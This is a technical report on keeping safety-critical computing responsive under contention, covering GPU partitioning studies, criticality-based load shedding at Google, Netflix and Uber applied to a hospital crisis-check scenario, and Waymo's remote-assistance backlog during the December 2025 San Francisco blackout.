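Until recently, MIG was a data-centre feature. In 2026 NVIDIA brought it to Jetson Thor, a computer for robots and other machines, with one partition of 12 SMs for general AI and graphics and another of 8 SMs for control or safety work. NVIDIA promises dedicated compute, cache and memory bandwidth for each. One early user reports in *Jetson Thor MIG support* that programs on the small partition hung at start-up whenever the large one was already busy, and that the small partition stayed unusable until he recreated it. NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce the fault. If the fault is real, a safety program that crashes might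 be unable to restart, so it is worth testing for before anyone relies on the feature.

### Two networks on one GPU

In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) compared these methods on an A100 and on two small Jetson computers, the Orin Nano and the Orin AGX. They used six image-classification networks and gave them one image at a time. First they ran each network alone and raised its speed until it began to miss deadlines. Its limit was the fastest speed at which it still met its deadlines in three further batches of 1,000 images.

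The study gives these limits as images per second. The table converts them into the time available for each image, in milliseconds.

| Network | A100, whole GPU | A100, MIG partition | Orin Nano, whole GPU | Orin Nano, green context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| ResNet18 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 14.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 27.8 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 16.4 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
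| ViT-L/32 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 41.7 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 19.2 | 19.2 | 30.3 | 55.6 |

MPS has the same limits as the whole GPU because it reserves nothing. The Jetson figures look surprisingly close to the A100's because the researchers optimised the networks for the Jetson but not for the A100. The MIG partition had three of the A100's seven compute clusters, so two equal partitions left one cluster unused.

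On the A100, the two largest networks ran no slower in the smaller partition. Martín and colleagues attribute this to the networks' heavy use of arithmetic, but a network limited by arithmetic should slow down when it loses more than half the arithmetic units. ConvNeXt Large did slow down in proportion in a separate test of average throughput. Something outside the GPU, such as the host processor, may have caused the slowest runs that set the limit, but the study does not examine this.

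The isolation test then ran two copies of a network together. One always worked at its limit, while the other started at one image per second and sped up. Any image that took longer than its allotted time counted as a timeout. The test is harsh because a network at its limit cannot absorb even a small delay.

For medium-sized networks on the A100, ordinary sharing produced the most timeouts, MPS reduced them considerably, and MIG kept them close to zero. Large networks had some timeouts even under MIG when the second copy ran fast. Small networks hardly interfered with each other under any method. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) likewise found no slowdown on an embedded chip with up to four other GPU programs running.

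On the Orin Nano, Green Contexts failed to isolate the two copies, although each had its own 4 SMs. With both partitions busy, the computer drew nearly 20 W, the most it supports, which caused the GPU's clock to fall repeatedly to about half its maximum speed. This power limit applied to the whole chip, as with Tesla's overheating screens. The researchers repeated the test on the Orin AGX, which has a larger power budget, with the same 4 SMs per network and the clock fixed at the Nano's top speed, and the timeouts almost disappeared.

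Martín and colleagues conclude that MIG gives the strongest timing guarantees of the three methods and that MPS is unsuitable for highly critical systems. They consider Green Contexts promising where power is plentiful, but see the lack of memory isolation as a drawback. They also conclude that no current method makes GPU timing completely predictable.

### Holding back the background work

Berth, a system from the University of Southern California, tries to use the capacity that partitions leave idle. Its developers noticed that the ordinary time-slicer can already interrupt any kernel but treats all programs alike. If the background program has no work waiting when an urgent request arrives, the time-slicer leaves the GPU to the request.

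Berth loads a small piece of software into each program and intercepts every kernel launch. It holds back new background kernels once a critical request launches its first kernel. After the request ends, it waits 0.5 ms before letting them through again, because under heavy load the next request often follows immediately. Between requests, it allows no new background kernel while it estimates that more than 1 ms of background work is waiting. It bases this estimate on a 12-second recording of the program running alone. It also cuts the background program's turns from about 2 ms to 0.5 ms, so that a long kernel already on the GPU delays critical requests less. None of this requires changes to the programs or to NVIDIA's driver. For language-model servers, which are almost never between requests, Berth instead lets background work use the spare time within each step.

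The short turns matter most when kernels are long. When ResNet-50 shared the GPU with a program running 62.8 ms matrix multiplications, 66.4% of its requests finished on time with held-back launches alone, about the same as with plain time slicing. Adding the short turns raised this to 95.1%. But short turns are not enough when many programs compete. With ten programs, one finished no requests on time.

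Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested 31 combinations of programs and loads on an A100. They started with deadlines of 15 to 130 ms and then varied them. The table gives averages over all the combinations.

| Method | Critical requests on time | Background work, compared with running alone |
|---|---|---|
| Critical programs alone | 97.9% | None |
| Berth | 95.8% | 48% |
| MIG | 88.4% | 14% |
| MPS, fixed partitions | 87.1% | 17% |
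| MPS, capped shares | 86.9% | 16% |
| Time slicing | 48.9% | 51% |
| MPS, no limits | 3.8% | 84% |

Berth thus recovered about as much capacity as time slicing and made far fewer requests late. Partitions did better in some cases. With two demanding background jobs at once, Berth got 81.1% of ResNet-50 requests done in time and MIG 90.7%, though MIG ran neither job. The averages also hide long delays. In the median combination, the 99th-percentile latency of Berth's worst-served program was 1.2 times its deadline, and in the worst combination 5 times. (The 99th percentile is the time that 99 of 100 requests stay within.)

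The developers also derive a formula for the longest delay that background work can add to a request:

delay ≤ min(f + k, n × s) + n × c

Here *f* is the 1 ms of work allowed to wait, *k* is the length of the longest background kernel, *n* is the number of turns the background program gets during the request, *s* is the length of a turn, and *c* is the time a switch takes, about 0.2 ms. The longest kernel in the language-model training lasted 15.3 ms. If training got four 0.5 ms turns during a request, the delay would be at most 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.8 ms. With the usual 2 ms turns, the delay could reach about 9 ms, which would leave a 5.3 ms request almost no margin before a 15 ms deadline.

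The formula holds only if the recording predicts the background kernels correctly, each background program launches its kernels from one thread, requests are far enough apart, and no other critical program competes. The first condition will often fail in practice. When the developers varied the length of the training texts, some steps ran up to 2.9 times longer than predicted, so the formula's limit did not strictly apply. The share of requests on time still fell by no more than 2.8 percentage points, which is reassuring about Berth's usual behaviour. Berth also does not control memory bandwidth, and a hostile program could lengthen its own turns.

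### Many small cores

Instead of sharing one large processor, tasks can move among many small ones, as they do in Sprave and colleagues' design for AMD's Versal AI engines. Each small processor, called a tile, has its own program and data memory. Three tiles run tasks, and a fourth is a dispatcher that assigns each incoming task to a free tile and gives critical work a second tile when a deadline gets close.

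The critical task was a particle filter, which estimates a car's position from laser measurements. It normally takes up to 15 ms and at worst 25 ms, and each result is due within 45 ms. Two filters normally fit on one tile because together they take up to 30 ms. In the worst case they take 50 ms, so a fixed plan has to give each its own tile.

The dispatcher initially assigns both filters to one tile, where the second waits for the first. Moving the second filter to another tile can take 0.2 ms. The dispatcher needs up to 0.1 ms to react and copy the data, and a less critical radar task may need another 0.1 ms to finish. The second filter therefore has to start or move by 45 − 25 − 0.2 = 19.8 ms. The first filter normally finishes by 15 ms, so the second doesn't need to move.

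This works well because the radar task is short. If the less critical task took 10 ms, as a stage of a neural network might, the dispatcher would have to decide at about 9.9 ms. The first filter normally takes 15 ms, so it would usually still be running then. The dispatcher would therefore claim the other tile almost every time, and most of the gain in capacity would be lost. The study did not include a neural network, so it does not show how well the design would suit one.

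The worst-case calculation relies partly on measurements, so it is not a full proof. The longest of 1,000 filter runs took 24.79 ms, which the researchers rounded up to 25 ms. They had good reason to trust this figure because the tiles are very regular and the longest runs came from the filter's largest permitted setting. A certifier might still want more margin than the 0.21 ms added by rounding.

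### What a designer can claim

With time slicing or unrestricted MPS, a designer can report little more than average speed on the workloads tested, because a new background program that queues more work could make most critical requests late.

Fixed partitions and Berth can support a claim about 99th-percentile latency if the team measures it on the final hardware, with the real background programs running and at full operating temperature. That may be enough for a content filter or a warehouse robot that can stop. But at 30 camera images per second, if 1% of results miss their deadline, one arrives late about every three seconds.

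More testing reduces the uncertainty but does not guarantee that timeouts won't occur. The final check by Martín and colleagues covered 3,000 images without a timeout. Even if those images were representative, the true rate could still be 1 timeout in 1,000 images, or about 108 an hour at 30 images per second.

None of the GPU methods is enough by itself to guarantee a worst-case running time. MIG comes closest because it removes the most sources of interference, but the designer would also need a fixed clock speed, enough power and cooling for every partition at once, and a proven upper limit on the network's running time when it runs alone. The Versal design makes the worst case easier to calculate because each task has a tile to itself while it runs. Where a late answer could kill someone, it is probably more practical to do as Nesti and colleagues did with their rover and include a simple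 controller, in a protected partition, that could take over from the network.

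## Ranking requests by criticality at Google, Netflix and Uber

An online service may receive thousands of requests a second from many callers. When it cannot answer them all in time, it can refuse some so that the rest still get a prompt answer, a practice called load shedding. Google, Netflix and Uber have published their methods for choosing which requests to refuse. A hospital could adapt these methods to keep crisis checks running during a rush of bookings.

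### How overload spreads

A busy server holds requests in a queue until it can handle them. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server that takes 100 ms to handle a request and queues up to ten requests for each one in progress. When the queue is full, a new request takes 1.1 seconds. If the caller gives up after one second, the server still does the work, but nobody uses the result.

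Callers that give up on a request often send it again, which can cause a retry storm. In another of Google's examples, an excess of 1% is enough to start one. A server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and refuses 100. A second later, the callers send those 100 again along with 10,100 new ones, so the server refuses 200, and a second after that it refuses 300.

If a server crashes, its requests move to the remaining servers and may crash them too. The crashes may continue even after traffic returns to normal, because fewer servers are left to handle it. Suppose a service ran well at 10,000 requests a second and began to fail at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

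Google's *Managing Load* describes a retry storm after the launch of the game Pokémon GO in 2016. When the game's overloaded servers returned many errors at once, players' phones all retried at nearly the same moment, in spikes of up to 20 times the previous peak. The game used Google's load balancer, a shared service that distributes traffic among servers, and the spikes helped to slow it down for all its other customers, which would have included any hospital using it.

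Niantic, the game's developer, later made the phones wait longer after each failure and added a random delay so that they would not retry together. Google's *Handling Overload* explains how the company also limits retries in its own systems. Each request gets at most three attempts, and a caller stops retrying once retries make up 10% of its requests. When a data centre is refusing most requests, the three-attempt limit alone would let traffic almost triple, but the 10% limit holds it to about 1.1 times the original. Only the layer directly above the overloaded server may retry, because if three layers each made three attempts, one request could turn into 27.

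### Google's four classes

Google gives every request one of four labels to determine which requests get an answer, because limits on retries only reduce the load.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Failure has a serious effect that users can see |
| CRITICAL | Failure has a visible effect that may be less severe; the default for live services |
| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Google expects some of these requests to fail at times; the default for batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later |
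| SHEDDABLE | Google expects some to fail often, and all of them to fail occasionally |

When a customer exceeds its quota, a server refuses that customer's requests in one class only if it is already refusing all of them in the lower classes. An overloaded server also refuses the lower classes sooner, usually based on its processor usage.

A server close to the user sets the request's label, and any further calls needed to handle the request, such as to another service and then a database, carry the same label unless an engineer overrides it. Google's teams used to have their own labels, which were often incompatible. In the hospital, a crisis check might call a second service to look up the patient's phone number. If that service could not read the label, it might refuse the lookup to keep up with bookings, and the nurse would get an alert with no number to call.

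A request's criticality is separate from its urgency. Search suggestions are useless unless they appear while a person is typing, but Google can drop them because the person can search without them.

The four classes come from the first edition of Google's book on running reliable online services. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a complete rewrite and includes a chapter on safety engineering that covers major outages in which no single component fails. Google's website still directs readers to the first edition's chapter on overload, so the four classes appear to remain its public guidance.

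### Netflix: pressing play and prefetching

Netflix ranks requests inside a single service, PlayAPI, which supplies the information and licence a device needs to start a video. Some requests come from people who have pressed play. Others are prefetch requests, which the app sends while someone browses so that a video starts faster if they choose it. If only the prefetch request fails, the video still plays after a slightly longer wait. Mendiratta and Fedorka report in *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* that prefetching made up half of all playback requests, so Netflix could refuse many requests without stopping playback.

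PlayAPI used to refuse user-started requests and prefetch requests equally. *Enhancing Netflix Reliability with Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding* (Mendiratta, Wang et al., 2024) describes a new limiter that guarantees 100% of each server's capacity to user-started requests and 0% to prefetching. These limits apply only when the server is full, so prefetching can use any spare capacity at other times. The server identifies the kind of request from a short header without reading the rest, so refusing a request takes little computation.

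To test the limiter, the engineers added a 2-second delay to prefetch calls, 99% of which normally finish within 200 ms. User-started requests failed as often as prefetch requests on a server with the old limiter, but all of them succeeded on a server with the new one.

A few months later, an outage stopped many people from streaming. When it ended, Android devices sent 12 times the usual number of prefetch requests, presumably because a backlog had built up. At one point PlayAPI refused more than half of all requests. The success rate fell as low as 20% for prefetch requests but stayed above 99.4% for user-started ones. This is strong evidence that the method works outside a planned test, although no server with the old limiter ran alongside for comparison. A hospital might find 99.4% too low because, unless retries succeed, it allows up to 6 failures in every 1,000 crisis checks.

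Netflix extended the method to services that measure load by processor use. In one experiment, a service that normally added servers at 45% processor use refused non-critical requests above 60% and critical ones above 80%. The engineers stopped it from adding servers and raised traffic past six times the normal volume. It kept answering a steady number of requests at a reasonable speed. Adding servers takes a few minutes, so in ordinary use the service starts at 45%, before it has to refuse any requests.

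Netflix also ranks retries by priority. Each caller tracks its ratio of retries to first attempts and, as the ratio rises, stops retrying low-priority calls first. If the servers are refusing most requests, callers stop retrying altogether.

### Uber: QALM and Cinnamon

Engineers on Uber's customer platform analysed six months of outages and found that they could have avoided or reduced 28% of them by dropping less important requests. Uber built a system called QALM to do this, which sorts requests into four levels: core infrastructure, the core steps of a trip, other features that users see, and internal traffic such as tests. QALM never drops requests in the top two levels, and it is most likely to drop internal traffic.

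QALM keeps a separate queue for each endpoint, an address where a service accepts one type of request. It classifies an endpoint as overloaded if even the shortest recent wait in its queue is above a threshold. A brief burst should not trigger this, because the queue soon clears and at least one request gets through quickly.

Uber tested one endpoint at 6,000 requests a second, with and without QALM. QALM kept the 99th-percentile latency under 400 ms by dropping 20% of the requests, all of them non-critical. Without it, responses took as long as 20 seconds. In another test, a critical and a non-critical caller each sent about 2,300 requests a second to the same endpoint, and all the critical requests succeeded. In a smaller test with five endpoints, QALM increased processor use by about 3%.

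InfoQ's *Uber Improves Resiliency of Microservices with Adaptive Load Shedding* (2024) reports that Uber has since replaced QALM with Cinnamon, which adjusts its limits continuously. Vaidya, Deshpande and Ma (2026), in *How Uber Conquered Database Overload*, explain why Uber also adopted Cinnamon for its databases. The previous database load shedder refused requests after a fixed wait, such as 5 ms, regardless of priority, so it dropped users' requests along with background jobs. The refused callers then retried together and overloaded the database again. Cinnamon ranks requests in six tiers and drops those in the lowest tier first.

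With Cinnamon, an overloaded database handled an average of 5,400 requests a second, compared with 3,000 under an older limiter, and the 99th-percentile latency for some writes fell from 3.1 seconds to 1.0. Vaidya and colleagues attribute these gains to refusing excess requests immediately, so the gains are not evidence that ranking requests helps.

### From user impact to harm

Google, Netflix and Uber rank requests by their effect on users and the business. Netflix protects requests to play a video, and when Uber tested QALM on its credit card service, the critical endpoint handled card applications, which can fail without seriously harming anyone. Ranking requests by the harm that failure could cause therefore requires adapting these companies' methods.

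A test that tracks only a commercial measure can miss safety failures. Netflix checks its labels by deliberately making requests fail and watching whether a measure such as successful playback drops. If a hospital did this with its crisis checks but tracked completed bookings, the failed checks would not affect the measure, and the results would support labelling them low priority. The hospital would have to send test messages about suicide and count the alerts that reach a nurse.

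Copying labels from call to call can also give the crisis check too low a label. If a patient's message arrives as an ordinary booking request, the check inherits the booking's label. Netflix lets a service lower a label but not raise it, because it wants mistakes corrected at the entry point. The hospital should therefore start the crisis check there, as a separate request in the top class. It must do so before any server can refuse the booking, or the message in a refused booking would never reach the detector.

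### A queue with two classes

Suppose one server takes 10 ms on average to handle a request. Each second it receives 10 safety requests and 85 commercial ones, so it is busy 95% of the time. The calculation below assumes that:

- requests arrive independently and at random, at steady average rates (a Poisson process);
- handling times for both kinds follow the same exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones;
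- the queue has unlimited room, and nobody gives up or retries;
- the server finishes each request before it starts another.

Let *m* be the average handling time, *s* the share of the server's time that safety requests need (0.10) and *c* the share that commercial requests need (0.85). If everyone waits in one line, the average wait before handling begins is:

wait = m × (s + c) / (1 − s − c) = 10 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 190 ms

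Now let safety requests go to the front, though they cannot interrupt the request in progress. When a new request arrives, the one in progress needs another *R* = m × (s + c) = 9.5 ms on average, counting the times when the server is idle. The average waits become:

safety wait = R / (1 − s) = 9.5 / 0.90 = 10.6 ms

commercial wait = R / ((1 − s) × (1 − s − c)) = 9.5 / (0.90 × 0.05) = 211 ms

A safety request waits only for the request in progress and any earlier safety requests. This cuts the wait for safety requests by 94% and lengthens the wait for commercial requests by 11%. Ranking does not reduce the total waiting time, but there are so few safety requests that moving them forward delays the others only slightly.

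Serving safety requests first also shortens their longest waits. Only 1 safety request in 100 then waits more than 51 ms, whereas 1 request in 100 waits more than 911 ms when all requests share one line.

If commercial traffic doubles to 170 requests a second, the server is never idle, so *R* rises to 10 ms and the safety wait to 10 / 0.90 = 11.1 ms. The commercial queue grows without limit, so the service has to refuse some commercial requests. Each refusal must take little server time, because the calculation ignores that time.

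The result depends heavily on short handling times. *R* is half the sum, over all kinds of request, of the arrival rate times the average squared handling time. Suppose one commercial request a second takes 300 ms and the other 84 are quick enough that the server is still busy 95% of the time. *R* is then about 50 ms, and safety requests wait 55 ms on average even though they go first. Long language-model replies can delay safety requests in this way unless the server can pause them.

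### Separate machines or a ranked pool

Before adopting ranking, Netflix considered putting user-started and prefetch requests on separate clusters (groups of servers). Mendiratta and colleagues acknowledge that this would have protected user-started requests from prefetch surges. But it would have needed more computing capacity, and engineers would have had to set up updates, scaling and alerts for another cluster. A shared cluster also lets user-started requests take over capacity prefetching normally uses.

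The queueing example shows what each side gains. The table adds a second identical machine, and its last row uses Erlang C, the standard formula for two servers with one queue.

| Arrangement | Average safety wait | Average commercial wait | Safety wait when commercial traffic exceeds capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, one line | 190 ms | 190 ms | Grows without limit |
| One machine, safety first | 10.6 ms | 211 ms | 11.1 ms |
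| Two machines, one for each kind | 1.1 ms | 57 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Two shared machines, safety first | 1.6 ms | 3.1 ms | 5.3 ms |

Safety requests wait least when they have their own machine, and surges in commercial traffic don't delay them, but that machine is idle 90% of the time. Sharing both machines cuts the commercial wait from 57 ms to 3.1 ms and normally adds only half a millisecond to the safety wait. It also lets the hospital handle up to 200 safety requests a second in an emergency, instead of 100 with a separate machine.

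A nurse would not notice any of these differences in how long a safety request waits, so faults are a better reason to separate safety requests from booking requests. Ranking controls which request a server handles next, but it can't help if a booking request crashes the server or a faulty booking update fills its memory. Google responded to the Pokémon GO retry storm by moving the game's traffic to its own group of load-balancing servers, enlarging that group and limiting the traffic it accepted. Netflix still keeps prefetch requests on separate clusters in some of the services PlayAPI calls, and runs those clusters closer to their limits than the others.

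A reasonable compromise for a safety function is to reserve enough separate machines for its expected peak load and let it use the shared pool for anything above that. The reserve may be expensive in the hospital's case, because the detector also has to read every booking message.

### Where ranking fails

Ranking stops working if every request is labelled critical. If 40 of the 85 commercial requests in the example carried the safety label, the average wait for requests with that label would rise from 10.6 ms to 19 ms. With 80 mislabelled it would be 95 ms, and with all 85 it would be 190 ms again. Each team has an incentive to mislabel its requests, since they get faster while other teams' requests wait longer.

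The hospital therefore needs to audit its labels. When Netflix tested the labels its teams had chosen, it found that some important requests had adequate fallbacks, while others were unintentionally critical. Quotas add a second safeguard. Google can set them separately for each class, so the hospital could allow the booking team no top-class requests. The quota has to measure actual work, though. Uber's database engineers once measured requests by the number of bytes processed, and a query that searched an entire table but returned one row counted the same as one that read a single row. Uber now limits how many requests each customer of the database can have in progress at once, even when the database is not overloaded.

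Ranking also can't help when safety requests alone exceed capacity. A policy of never dropping certain requests, like QALM's, doesn't add the capacity to answer them. During a popular live event at Netflix, critical requests took capacity from everything else and some still failed. In the queueing example, 110 safety requests a second would add 10 to the queue every second, and after a minute a new one would wait about 6 seconds.

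Google expects services to have enough capacity for all expected CRITICAL and CRITICAL_PLUS traffic. It also recommends that overloaded services return less accurate answers that take less computation. When the hospital's classifier is overloaded, the system could fall back on a list of words and phrases like the one Cerebral used, which would miss some crises but needs very little processor time.

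One service that ignores the label can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the crisis check waits 10.6 ms at the first server and then calls a patient database that is equally busy but puts all requests in a single queue. The check waits another 190 ms there, for a total of about 201 ms. Engineers can find such services by tracing where high-priority requests go, as Netflix does. An outside supplier may be unable to read the hospital's labels, in which case the hospital needs a separate allowance for crisis checks.

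All these protections need regular drills because they rarely run in normal operation. Google recommends keeping a few servers near overload so that engineers notice if load shedding has stopped working. Netflix directs artificial surges at test clusters that handle live traffic, preferably while the responsible engineers are at work, and stops every test if customers are affected. In one drill, traffic rose to four times its normal level. The cluster refused some requests at first, then added three servers, and was answering every request after about three minutes. A hospital could run the same drill with artificial bookings and mix in test crisis messages to check that the alerts still reach a nurse on time.

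## Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves but can send requests for advice to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco triggered so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars waited at dark traffic lights, and a few got in the way of emergency vehicles.

### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers cross in the order they arrive, but sometimes a car also sends a request for a person to confirm that it may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

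Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The cars had no notable trouble for the first five hours of the blackout. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

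Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. The figures do not give a failure rate for dark signals, because Waymo counted stops for any reason, including ordinary congestion. They also leave out how long each stop lasted, so the 96% would include a stop in which a car blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away.

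City agencies told a public hearing in March 2026 that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had asked seven companies how they use remote staff. A request normally goes through these steps:

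1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently go ahead.
2. Software matches the request with a free agent who has passed the certification for that kind of task.
3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the question. Waymo says it usually finds the answer before the agent replies.
4. The agent looks at the situation and sends advice, on average within seconds of the request.
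5. The car compares the advice with what it sees around it, then follows or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back to a "work assignment pool" and takes the next request from any car.

Dark signals were an exception to the third step. Waymo told the Commission that a car uncertain about an intersection with dark signals waits until an agent has handled its request. The agent's advice was therefore not optional at these intersections, and a slow response kept the car stopped.

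Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines and serve six American cities. The cars share these agents, so an agent who is busy with one car is unavailable to the others. Their tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean, which mostly serves the business, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents can take only the tasks they are certified for, which works a little like partitioning. Collisions, for example, go to a senior team in the United States.

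Netflix can start more servers within minutes, but Waymo can't add agents that quickly, because an agent has to pass a background check, train on simulations and pass a test for each type of request.

### When every car asks at once

Waymo plans its staffing using request rates by city and time of day, along with expected mileage. This works well as long as cars send requests for unrelated reasons, because increases from some cars are then offset by decreases from others.

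Suppose a robotaxi company has 40 agents who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 80 a minute. (The figures in this example are invented.) On an ordinary day, its cars send an average of 40 requests a minute. If the cars send requests independently, more than 80 will arrive in one minute about once in 200 years. A planner who relied on that calculation would think the company had twice the staff it needed.

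A blackout breaks the assumption of independence, because one event raises the same question in hundreds of cars. Let requests rise to 200 a minute for ten minutes:

requests received = 200 × 10 = 2,000

requests cleared = 80 × 10 = 800

requests left waiting = 2,000 − 800 = 1,200

wait for the last request = 1,200 / 80 = 15 minutes

The backlog grows by 120 requests a minute, which take the agents a minute and a half to clear, so each minute of the surge adds 1.5 minutes to the wait. Any car that sends a request after the first 80 seconds waits more than two minutes, long enough to count as a stop under the Commission's definition. If cars go back to sending 40 requests a minute after the surge, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes half an hour to disappear.

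The calculation assumes that agents answer requests in order of arrival and that every car waits for its answer. Some cars would resolve the question themselves, which would shorten the queue. But an answer that arrives after ten minutes may no longer fit the scene, and the car would then have to ask again. If that happened with one answer in four, the agents would in effect clear 60 requests a minute, and 1,400 would be waiting at the end of the surge. Clearing those would take another 23 minutes, even if no new requests came in.

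The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders and its customer support. San Francisco's emergency department made 31 calls to the hotline, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes a passenger in a stationary car who gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked. It is unclear whether either service shared staff with remote assistance, but even if a company plans each team separately, all of them could be short of people on the same evening.

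### Whether it was a safety failure

The confirmation check fails closed, so a car that gets no answer does not cross. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for the people in the car, but it can endanger people elsewhere, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance that the car has delayed. City agencies reported delays rather than injuries, but a 40-minute delay can kill someone, so a prompt answer is safety-critical whenever the waiting car is blocking a road.

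Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission's new rules to address, and that its cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. The second claim may well be true, but it concerns how well each car drives, and the trouble on 20 December came from what hundreds of cars did together.

Within days of the blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

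Before Waymo had explained the stops, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that the wireless network might have failed, that the cars might have rejected the advice they got, or that Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests during a surge. He warned that poor sorting can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and in such a jam, answering the blocked car's request before the blocking car's gets neither car moving. Waymo later confirmed a backlog but did not say whether poor sorting made it worse.

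Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane has reached a safe state. A "minimal risk condition" is the engineering term for the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue, and Smith wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard. If a car simply pauses in traffic where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than Waymo claims.

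Other fallbacks were possible. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe if a request goes unanswered for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff, but during the blackout the connection seems to have worked while answers came late. A time limit could have made the cars treat a late answer like a lost connection, much as a watchdog treats a program that stops responding as failed. The limit would have to expire before the car entered the intersection or got boxed in, since a car stuck in a jam may have nowhere to pull over.

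No published evidence shows that cabin checks or other commercial tasks delayed the confirmation requests, and the backlog Waymo describes consisted of those requests. But the ride service did keep cars in the area. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the March hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause service because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. That protects riders as well as revenue, because a passenger left on a dark street may be worse off than one in a slow car. Waymo also said the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

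### What came out in 2026

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) records Waymo's lawyer claiming at a conference on 9 January that the number of stopped cars was confidential. Waymo released its count three weeks later. In its letter to Senator Markey, it still withheld how often cars ask for help, its staffing ratios and its operating procedures, calling them trade secrets. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that none of the seven companies would say how often their staff intervene.

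The same investigation examined network latency closely, and Markey plans legislation that covers it. A latency limit would have done little to help in the blackout. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American offices and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines, while the stops the Commission counts last at least two minutes. A limit on the total time from request to answer would be more useful.

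At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had created a triage-type system for operational problems. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. Waymo has not disclosed how it ranked requests during the blackout, or whether a car in front of a fire truck now gets an answer before a car on an empty street.

New robotaxi rules focus on contact with emergency services. According to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), California has required robotaxi companies since 1 July to answer a dedicated hotline within 30 seconds and to keep cars out of areas that first responders mark off. Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed similar federal rules that month, which would give companies two minutes to comply with a request to avoid an area. A company could meet both deadlines and still leave its cars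 waiting 15 minutes for an agent to answer a confirmation request.

San Francisco soon had more trouble with stuck robotaxis. On 4 July, more than 30 Waymos blocked the only parking area for the fireworks for hours (KQED, 2026). In November, Waymos held up traffic during flooding. Neither incident has been traced to a backlog of requests, so the causes may differ from the blackout's, but in both cases one local event affected many cars at once.

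### Comparing the remedies

The table shows four remedies applied to the hypothetical surge of 200 requests a minute for ten minutes. It excludes requests that arrive after the surge.

| Remedy | Most requests waiting | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| Cars ask 70% less often | Almost none | Seconds |
| Agents answer 10 urgent requests a minute first | 1,200 | About a second for urgent requests, 15 minutes for others |
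| 60 more agents join after five minutes | 600 | 3 minutes |
| The company suspends service after five minutes and requests stop | 600 | 7.5 minutes |

Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. This takes few resources and prevents the backlog from forming, but it reduces a human check that Waymo introduced out of caution. Without figures on how often agents told a car to wait, outsiders can't judge how much safety that check provided. The change is also specific to blackouts, so after an earthquake, cars might send just as many requests about rubble and crowds.

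Ranking requests by criticality would get the few most urgent cars answered quickly, since one of the 40 agents becomes free every 0.75 seconds on average. But the company has to know which cars are urgent. A firefighter behind a stopped robotaxi can report that it is, but on 20 December the city's calls went to a hotline that kept people on hold. The hotline therefore needs its own staff, who remain available when requests from cars surge.

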